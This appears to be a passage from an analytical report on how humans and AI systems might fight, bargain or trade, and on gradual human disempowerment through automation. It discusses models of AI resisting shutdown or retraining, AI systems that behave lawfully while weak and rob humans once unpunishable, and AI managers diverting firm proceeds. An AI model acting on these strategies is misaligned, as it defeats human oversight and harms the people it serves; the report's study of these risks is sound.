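If war destroys a fifth of the pot, they can disagree by up to 25 percentage points and still find a deal. If it destroys only 1%, a disagreement of slightly more than one point is enough to cause a war. (This is the correct form of another condition that Goldstein's paper misprints. In the printed version, two sides who agreed that the AI had a 70% chance of winning would find no deal at all.)

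Humanity and an AI system seem quite likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war. Goldstein observes that nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory. People and AI have never fought a war, and one might take place largely on computer networks, where there are few past conflicts to learn from. AI systems may also behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training.

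None of this would matter if both sides were equally unsure and made the same estimate. But an AI might weigh the evidence very differently from people, and Goldstein expects many people to regard AI systems as docile tools that could never win. Suppose humanity thought the AI had no chance of winning, while the AI put its chance at 30%. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what was at stake, humanity would offer at most 20% of the total and the AI would demand at least 24%, so they could not reach a deal. Each side might also bluff, and bluffs are harder to detect when neither side can measure the other's strength.

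Better tests, war games and research into how AI systems reach their decisions would all help. Goldstein also suggests designing AI systems to analyse information in ways more like people's. These measures are worth taking, but they would not remove the reason for preventive war. If people accurately forecast that humanity's chance of winning was about to fall from 95% to 30%, they would have a stronger reason to attack.

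### Keeping a war limited

Even enemies at war often hold back, for example by sparing civilians, stopping at a border or not using nuclear weapons, although no court could make them. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with focal points, which are obvious places to stop that each side expects the other to recognise. Similarly, people who have to pick the same number without talking tend to choose 1.

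Goldstein describes a game in which limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and total war 0.1. A side that fights without limits while its opponent holds back gets 0.3 and leaves the opponent with nothing. If each side expects the other to hold back, both do best by holding back. By this report's own calculation from his numbers, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same.

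Many of the usual focal points might be missing from a war with AI. Both sides in a human war have civilians, so each can spare the other's in the hope of protecting its own. An AI may have no civilians, and any copy of it might join the fighting. It may also have no territory, and its data centres, the most obvious targets, may be in human cities. The distinction between biological and conventional weapons would also mean little to a system that cannot catch a disease.

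Goldstein proposes some imaginative ways to create such limits. People could give AI systems bodies, or clearly separate civilian models from military ones. They could publish a list in advance that matches each human city to a computer cluster they would destroy if AI systems destroyed that city. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed a similar list for nuclear war in 1955. People could even give AI systems their own state, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a conflict might be about its border instead of everyone's survival.

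A separate territory for the AI would give both sides an obvious place to stop. But it would also let the AI build machines without human workers watching, which might cause the power shift that makes preventive war attractive. Goldstein also suggests that democratic institutions might keep the peace, since democracies almost never fight one another. He is open to making AI systems citizens of existing democracies or founding a democratic AI state. Neither idea addresses the problem that an AI able to copy itself could create as many voters as its computers could run.

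Other proposals aim to keep AI systems from acting together. Schelling observed that a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. Goldstein hopes that AI systems with very different designs, or with loyalties to different countries, would also struggle to coordinate. This approach is more practical than founding a state, and it doesn't require an agreement with the AI systems.

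### Trade, theft and property rights

An AI that needs something people own can buy it or steal it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) shows that an AI that wants zinc for making paperclips and cares nothing about human welfare will still trade for it if it expects people to punish theft. The threat is credible only if people would lose less by punishing a theft than from the theft itself. It works against a moderately powerful AI that cannot evade punishment, but less well against many small thefts, each too minor to be worth pursuing, unless people punish some of them at a loss to discourage the rest.

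Under present law an AI is its developer's property, so it has little to gain from honest trade. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this pushes both sides towards violence. Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals. The company would rather have an AI that shares 80%, so it will shut the AI down or retrain it. That gives the AI reason to resist, and its resistance gives people and governments more reason to attack.

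They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. In their basic version, peace is worth 3,000 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1,000. If one side attacks a peaceful opponent, the attacker gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. The numbers only illustrate the incentives.

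Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not change much, because it already expects people to switch it off. Promising not to switch it off would not work well either, because people could not make the promise credible as AI systems grew stronger, and keeping it would make the AI better off only by making people worse off.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights that corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People might promise an AI computing power in return for a cure for a disease, and a court could enforce the bargain. No court could enforce a contract in which humanity and AI promised not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Peace would come instead from a very large number of small, profitable exchanges that a war would end.

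Trade has to be very profitable to have this effect. With the numbers above, attacking a peaceful opponent would be worthwhile unless trade added more than 2,000 to each side's gain from peace. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do best to attack. If trade doubled the value of peace to 6,000, each side would keep the peace only if it thought the other was more likely than not to do so. (These are original calculations.) *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a game where people either trust an AI or move against it first. Peace and conflict can both be stable, but only conflict remains once the AI's incentive to confront people is strong enough.

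An AI cannot legally own anything at present, and granting it property rights would also remove that advantage for humanity. A larger share gives the AI more to lose, but it may also improve its chance of winning. In the earlier example, raising the share from 0.1% to 1% raises the chance of victory the AI needs for fighting to be worthwhile from 0.125% to 1.25%. If the extra property raised its actual chance by more than that difference of 1.125 percentage points, war would become more attractive to it.

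*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the worry that an AI might behave well until an AI-owned corporation, or A-corp, had made it rich, then turn on people. The paper replies that AI systems with bad goals would gather resources anyway, by less visible means, whereas the law could confiscate an A-corp's assets and close it. It adds that honest A-corps would have their own reasons to stop rogue AI systems. The point about visibility is good, because people can respond sooner to an AI whose accounts they can see, but confiscation would work only while humans could still enforce it.

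Trade also requires people to have something worth buying, and Salib and Goldstein expect that they will for longer than many people think. Even an AI that did every job better than people might pay them for some of the work, so that it could use its limited time for more valuable tasks. But they acknowledge that the most capable systems might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from attacking them.

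### Whether the strong would go on trading

The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks AI systems would mostly remain peaceful even after they became much stronger than people. He expects many competing systems, none able to take over alone. War is wasteful and risky, so an AI would usually do better by working, trading and growing rich under the law. Once people were too weak to be a threat, AI systems would gain little by attacking them.

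Barnett also thinks AI systems would want to protect property rights out of self-interest. Modern societies don't seize the wealth of everyone over 80, although the old could hardly resist. Younger people know that they might be next. An AI might likewise worry that if AI systems robbed humans, newer systems would later rob it. In an outline of his argument, he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

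Barnett's critics reply that AI systems could obey the law while they were weak and break it once nobody could punish them, so years of good behaviour would be little evidence of how they would act later. The critics add that if AI systems could disempower people by acting together, each might prefer a share of humanity's property to a continued peace in which humans kept most of the resources. Barnett doubts that AI systems with different goals would unite in this way, and he expects any growth in their ability to coordinate to be gradual enough for people to see it coming.

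How tempting the spoils would be depends on how much people still own. Suppose AI systems were certain to win and a war would destroy 5% of all resources. They would gain by robbing people who held 40% of the total, but lose by robbing people who held 1%. Barnett's claim that weak humans would not be worth attacking is therefore most convincing at the end of the transition. The dangerous time would be earlier, when people still owned a great deal but could no longer defend it. (This is an original example, and a war against very weak opponents might destroy much less than 5%.)

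Some critics doubt that the losses from a war would matter to an AI with large enough ambitions. An AI that hoped to use the energy of whole stars might regard 50 years of rebuilding on Earth as a minor delay. People could also remain a threat despite their weakness if they could still build a rival AI.

Barnett concedes that there would be a real problem if AI systems acquired most of the world's capital within a few years but had no political rights. Human governments would be tempted to tax or confiscate the capital, and the AI systems would have the means to resist. He hopes that flexible institutions could adjust. But democracies rarely hand over that much power so quickly, so this adjustment would be much harder than letting an AI have a bank account.

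Even a lasting peace might be bad for people. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that a bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed. If people would lose most of their land and energy in a conflict, they might accept a peaceful deal that left them worse off than before AI existed.

Mohseni's model shows what people need to avoid this if the AI doesn't care about them. Suppose AI makes human-held resources five times as productive, so that people need only a fifth of all resources to live as well as before. An AI that pays them this fifth keeps 80% and has the benefit of their work. If it could take everything and still be more than 80% as productive without people, it would have no reason to pay. People could still protect themselves by threatening to impose costs. Against a fully independent AI, they would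 have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce with all the world's resources. (The fivefold gain is an original illustration of the model's conditions, and it assumes that keeping human labour and institutions going takes no more than a fifth of resources.)

Mohseni concludes that as AI grows more capable, people will come to depend on AI systems caring about them. That follows only if people's leverage declines, which he assumes but doesn't prove. New kinds of work that only people could do might preserve it. But his distinction between peace and prosperity matters to the argument from resources, because an AI that bargained with humanity might still end up with most of what humanity has.

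### States that fear one another's AI

These models represent humanity as a single player, but governments may fear one another's AI as much as they fear AI itself. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what rivals might do if the United States seemed close to building AI that could give it a decisive strategic advantage. The rivals might attack first, and might even accept a risk of nuclear war, if they thought their countries' survival was at stake. It is far from clear that AI could give any country such an advantage, but even a mistaken fear of it could start a war. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is.

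The United States could try to reassure its rivals by promising not to threaten their survival, however capable its AI became, but it would be hard to make this promise believable. The penalty for breaking it might seem large today but be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made vastly richer. Leaders also get replaced, and those who stay may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

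Spending money to prove good intentions would not solve the problem. Patell and Guest explain that an aggressive country would be at least as willing to pay, because avoiding an attack now would let it dominate everyone later. A country could instead place assets in escrow and recover them only if it kept its promise, but the assets would have to be worth more to it than world domination.

A stronger guarantee would make the threatened act impossible, perhaps by building AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons or that refuse to help attack other countries. Rivals would then need to verify how those systems behave, rule out secret ones, and confirm that the systems wouldn't help build successors without the same limits. Developers cannot yet guarantee that a system will always refuse a forbidden request.

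An attack is easier to prevent if rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use that advantage against them. A combination of diplomacy, legal limits and published rules for AI behaviour might then lower their fear enough to prevent an attack, even if no single measure would convince them.

Preventive action between states could help or hinder humanity as a check on AI. A government that attacked a rival's data centres might unintentionally stop a dangerous AI. But a government that feared domination might develop its own AI more recklessly to keep up, as Patell and Guest note. A war would also use up weapons and destroy power stations that people might later need against an AI.

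## Whether humans would keep control of what they own

People can fight or bargain with an AI system only if they can still direct the factories, police and armies they own. They could lose that ability by letting AI systems take over the work of running those things. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI steadily replaces people, without any seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that it could happen even if AI improved slowly and no AI system ever plotted against anyone.

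### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well. They think this is partly because people can put pressure on these institutions by voting, striking or refusing to buy things, but more because the institutions have always needed human work. That need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it.

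In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A worker can spend her wage on coffee, and farmers, shippers and cafés supply it to earn her money. If AI does her job, she loses that wage, so firms have less reason to make what she wants, and she can no longer threaten to strike.

Firms might give up human control without wanting to. If AI makes faster and better decisions, a company that has a person approve each one will lose business to a company that doesn't. Employment taxes and safety rules also add to the cost of human workers but not to the cost of AI. The pressure to replace people would be strongest in work that moves too fast for them to follow. Young people who expect machines to take over a profession will stop training for it, which would leave fewer people able to take the work back.

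Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Rentier states can use that money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and their citizens have less influence because the state doesn't need their taxes.

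The comparison has exceptions. Norway found oil in 1969 and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. A state's source of income therefore doesn't determine how it treats its citizens. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army, and a highly automated state might not need its citizens for that work.

Culture has depended on people too, because ideas needed human minds to spread. An idea that ruined the communities that believed it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write and recommend most of what people read, a harmful idea could spread without a healthy population to carry it. This affects control of property because culture shapes what owners want. An investor who gets all her news and advice from AI might keep every legal right over her shares but never think of giving an order the AI would advise against.

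### How the pressure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power can also influence the state, so a state that still serves its citizens might not repair an economy that no longer does. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to sway governments and public opinion. AI companies already have a commercial reason to oppose some regulation, and they will have more money to oppose it with as they grow.

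Fixing a problem in one area can also move it to another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would have enough to eat, but they would depend on the government for money when it no longer needed their taxes.

Many governments eventually restricted smoking while the tobacco industry was still rich, so the tobacco example is better evidence that economic power can delay a correction than that it can prevent one. A delay of decades could still be too long if people were losing the means to make the correction.

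Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. These figures would help show how much human property AI systems already run, which today's statistics don't show.

### What owners would earn after automation

Some economists expect AI to make the owners of capital much richer. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models of an economy in which machines can do all human work. In the simplest, output is

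Y = AK + BL

where K is capital, L is labour, and A and B are their productivities. Labour's share of income is BL/(AK + BL). Machines can build more machines, but the number of workers hardly changes, so this share falls towards zero.

Suppose workers earn $60 trillion of the world's income and capital earns $40 trillion. If capital's income doubled every year and wages stayed the same, workers would receive 43% of all income after one year, 4.5% after five and 0.15% after ten. Their influence as earners and customers would almost vanish without anyone taking a pay cut. (This is an original example.)

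A limited supply of land would make little difference to this. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if land earns 5% of income, full automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. Labour could keep a steady share if machines built other machines unaided but consumer goods still required people. This holds only under a special assumption about how workers and machines combine. People might also keep paying humans for childcare, sport and religious services. Wages could rise or fall, depending on which technologies improve fastest.

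None of this had begun when Trammell and Korinek revised their paper in September 2025. Capital's share of income had risen only modestly, and they thought other causes could easily explain the rise. They describe what would follow from full automation but give no date for it.

Trammell and Patel conclude in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest when automation arrived, or to their heirs. At present, capital becomes less useful as it accumulates, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. This lowers the return on capital and raises wages. Once robots can use the extra hammers, that limit disappears.

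Money would also buy more than it does now. A rich founder today has to find talented people and persuade them to work for her, and the best may refuse. If she could run a thousand copies of an excellent AI engineer, she could turn her wealth into results far more easily. On this view, humans would stay in command because the AI systems would be working for them.

### Whether present owners would own the new capital

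*Dos Capital*, a critique by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but points out that several of those premises are unstated. These are that humans will remain the main owners of capital, that they will invest sensibly in a world full of better investors, and that everyone will keep respecting private property even if one person's holdings become enormous.

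*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay by Beren Millidge, cites the decline of European landowners as a reason to doubt the first two assumptions. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics, and the new factories and railways needed a great deal of investment. Yet within 100 to 200 years the landowners were a minor force.

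One reason Millidge gives is that the most valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories, and owning a lot of farmland didn't guarantee a successful switch. Another is that landowners could not buy a share of everything. Much of the growth came from new firms, and an industrialist who started with one mine could reinvest the profits without needing an aristocrat's money. An index fund has a similar weakness today because it mostly holds established companies. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors can rarely buy into those firms.

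Commenters on the essay disagree about how badly the landowners did. One says that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replies that people notice the noble families that survived and forget the ones that didn't. Both could be right, because a family can keep all its land while its share of the nation's wealth collapses.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the industrialists who overtook the aristocracy were people, so humanity's share of the world's capital did not fall. For humanity to lose its position as the aristocracy did, humans would have to lose ownership, or at least control, of the new capital. An AI cannot own a company under present law, so the likelier route is a firm with human shareholders in which AI managers make every decision and spend part of the proceeds on their own aims.

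Such a leak matters more the faster it compounds. Suppose AI systems effectively control 1% of all capital and people control the other 99%. By the parity formula, if the AI-controlled capital grows 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest, it catches up in 46 years. If it grows 50 points faster, it catches up in nine. A company that loses a fixed sum every year to a dishonest AI manager has a much smaller problem, because the loss doesn't grow.

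### A pension fund, link by link

Suppose a pension fund with $100 billion owns 0.5% of an AI company. A retired teacher's pension is worth $500,000, or 1/200,000 of the fund, so her part of the company is one 40-millionth. She has a claim on the fund but no direct claim on the company. The table shows how an order from her would pass to the machines in a typical arrangement, though the details vary between countries.

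| Who | What they can order | How AI could weaken the order |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | Almost nothing, though she can complain and may be able to vote for a trustee | AI summarises the fund's reports for her |
| The fund's trustees | Hire or dismiss the investment manager and set a voting policy | They judge the manager by an AI's analysis |
| The investment manager | Sell the shares or vote them in elections for directors | AI decides how to vote on thousands of companies |
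| The company's directors | Appoint or dismiss the chief executive | AI writes the reports they read |
| The chief executive | Tell staff to change or stop a system | Nobody can say how the firm would run without it |
| The engineers | Shut the system down | The system supplies the readings they rely on |

Even a shareholder's formal rights are limited. Behar (2026), in *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism*, lists the rights to vote for directors, ask for information and raise concerns with management. None of these lets a shareholder order the company to switch off a model. The fund's 0.5% stake is also too small to win a vote, so the trustees would need the support of investors who together hold a hundred times as much.

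An order from the teacher has to pass through five people. If each has a 90% chance of carrying it out faithfully, the chance that all five do is 59%. At 70% each, it is 17%. These figures assume the five act independently, which they would not if they all relied on the same AI.

The teacher had almost no say even before AI, but the chain still ended with people who understood the work and could stop it, or refuse a bad order and call a newspaper. Automation would weaken these lower links. It could also keep bad news from reaching people higher up, who would not order a shutdown without a reason to think something was wrong.

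Some forms of ownership would give people more control than others. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare several ways of sharing the income from AI. A basic income gives people very little control, because they can only vote for politicians who regulate the companies. A government fund that owns shares gives the state a vote inside the companies as well. Giving shares to citizens lets them vote in the companies directly. The extreme case is to give each citizen some machines, fitted with a device that lets her redirect, shut down or destroy them.

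Trammell and Ho admit that the last idea might sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly. Its attraction is that people could switch off capital, much as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. It would bypass all five links in the pension chain, but the owner would still have to know when to press the button, and the device would have to work against a system that was trying to disable it.

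### What enforces a title

If a tenant refuses to leave, the landlord goes to court, a judge orders an eviction and the police carry it out. If the police fail, the state can call on soldiers. At every step, the landlord's title depends on people following the law.

Kulveit and colleagues explain that governments are tied to the public through their soldiers and police. A government cannot badly mistreat the groups these people come from, because they might overthrow it or let someone else do so. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Robots and AI surveillance would weaken both restraints and might let a government break up protests before they had properly started. AI could also come to draft and interpret laws that most people could not understand without its help.

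If machines replace officials and soldiers, the security of property depends on whom the machines obey. If they obey courts and elected governments, property could be safer than ever, because they would not take bribes or mutiny. If they obey a small group, everyone else keeps their property only while that group allows it. If they pursue goals of their own, owners have no force to back their deeds. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares claiming to own a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. The comparison is fair for an AI that nobody could punish, but much too strong for one that needs human technicians and faces human police.

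Barnett hoped that AI systems would protect human property for fear that seizing it would set a precedent. Mowshowitz replies that they could rob humans while respecting one another's property, and that groups with great wealth but little power have often been robbed this way. This is a good objection, because governments have seized a minority's property many times without ending property rights for everyone else.

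Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some power by being able to do damage, even when nobody needs their work. In a comment under their essay, someone who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that a biological weapon threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines, and that if the threat did work, the state would have a reason to want fewer people and to watch them more closely. Both replies seem right, and an ability to harm mostly other humans gives people little leverage over an AI.

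### Delegates who displaced their principals

Rulers have lost power to their own servants before. In the 7th and 8th centuries, the Merovingian kings of the Franks left much of the work of government to an official called the mayor of the palace. One mayor, Pippin, asked the pope whether a man without power should be called king, and the pope reportedly said it was better to give the title to the man who had the power. In 751 Pippin deposed the last Merovingian king and took the crown.

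In Egypt, a sultan built up an army of slave soldiers, the Mamluks. In 1250 they murdered his son and successor, then ruled the country for more than 250 years. Japan's emperors kept their throne but lost most of its powers. For most of the time from the late 12th century to 1868, military rulers called shoguns governed in the emperor's name.

These cases don't show how often delegates take over. Most delegates never try, and for centuries owners have grown rich by employing managers who understood the business better than they did. The police can arrest a manager who steals, and shareholders can replace him. But the mayors, Mamluks and shoguns commanded the soldiers, so their nominal masters had no stronger force to call on.

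A principal can sometimes regain control of its agents. The Janissaries, an elite corps of the Ottoman army, killed Sultan Osman II in 1622 and resisted military reform for much of the next two centuries. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826, but only after he had secured other troops who would fight for him. By analogy, owners who want to be able to dismiss their AI systems need some police, power-station staff and soldiers who can work without AI. Keeping those people trained would cost money every year, even when nothing went wrong.

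In some ways an AI agent is easier to dismiss than a mayor of the palace. It has no noble family or private estates, and a firm might replace it with a rival company's model within days. Easy replacement protects well against a single AI that serves its owner badly, especially if a second AI checks the first one's work. It protects less against dependence on AI in general, because the replacement is also an AI.

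Loyal AI could also strengthen its owners. A commenter on Millidge's essay argues that if people can make AI reliably share their goals, they will no longer be at a disadvantage in the new economy. It would be as if aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had the same share of all industrialists and workers, all devoted to making the aristocrats richer.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would not be enough. Each AI could do exactly what its user asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. A company's AI would cut staff and lobby against regulation because the company told it to, and a government's AI would make the government less dependent on voters. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

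Their reply is convincing about people who have no powerful AI working for them, but less so about humanity as a whole, because in this case humans are still giving the orders. Honest AI advisers might also warn those humans about the drift and help them agree on a remedy. The drift would threaten human control itself if every owner who tried to slow it down lost out to competitors.

### Humanity's share and most people's share

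Humans could therefore keep nearly all the world's capital while most of them lost any say in its use. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public shares held by households. The next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorest half owned 1%.

If all income followed that pattern, the average household in the top 1% would receive 2,700 times as much as the average household in the bottom half. Yet if total income also grew a hundredfold, the bottom half would still average twice today's mean income. They would be comfortable and have almost no economic influence. (This original calculation leaves out wages, taxes and benefits.)

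Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems and their owners outbid ordinary people for land and energy, and ordinary people can no longer afford basic goods even though the economy is very rich.

Whole countries could fall behind in the same way. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop when workers are no longer needed. Natural resources would not make up for the loss, since they earn only about 5% of the world's income.

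Concentrated ownership has mixed effects on humanity's ability to check an AI. A few thousand owners with loyal AI systems and robot guards could cut off a rogue AI, perhaps faster than a parliament could. But the rogue AI would have to deceive only those few thousand people, or corrupt the systems that advise them. If ownership and the power to switch off AI systems were spread among millions, a rogue AI would have to get past many more people, although they might take longer to agree.

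Whether most people kept a real share would depend on redistribution. Trammell and Patel think automation would make this easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. But a robot factory doesn't need a skilled local workforce, so its owners could build the next one wherever taxes were lowest. Countries would therefore have to cooperate to tax capital heavily, and the country that attracted the most capital might soon be too strong for the others to pressure.

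Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already support many people who do not work, including the elderly and the disabled, and that this support need not end. But those people can vote, and most have relatives whose work the state still needs. A population that wanted firmer guarantees of support would do best to demand them while a strike could still halt production.
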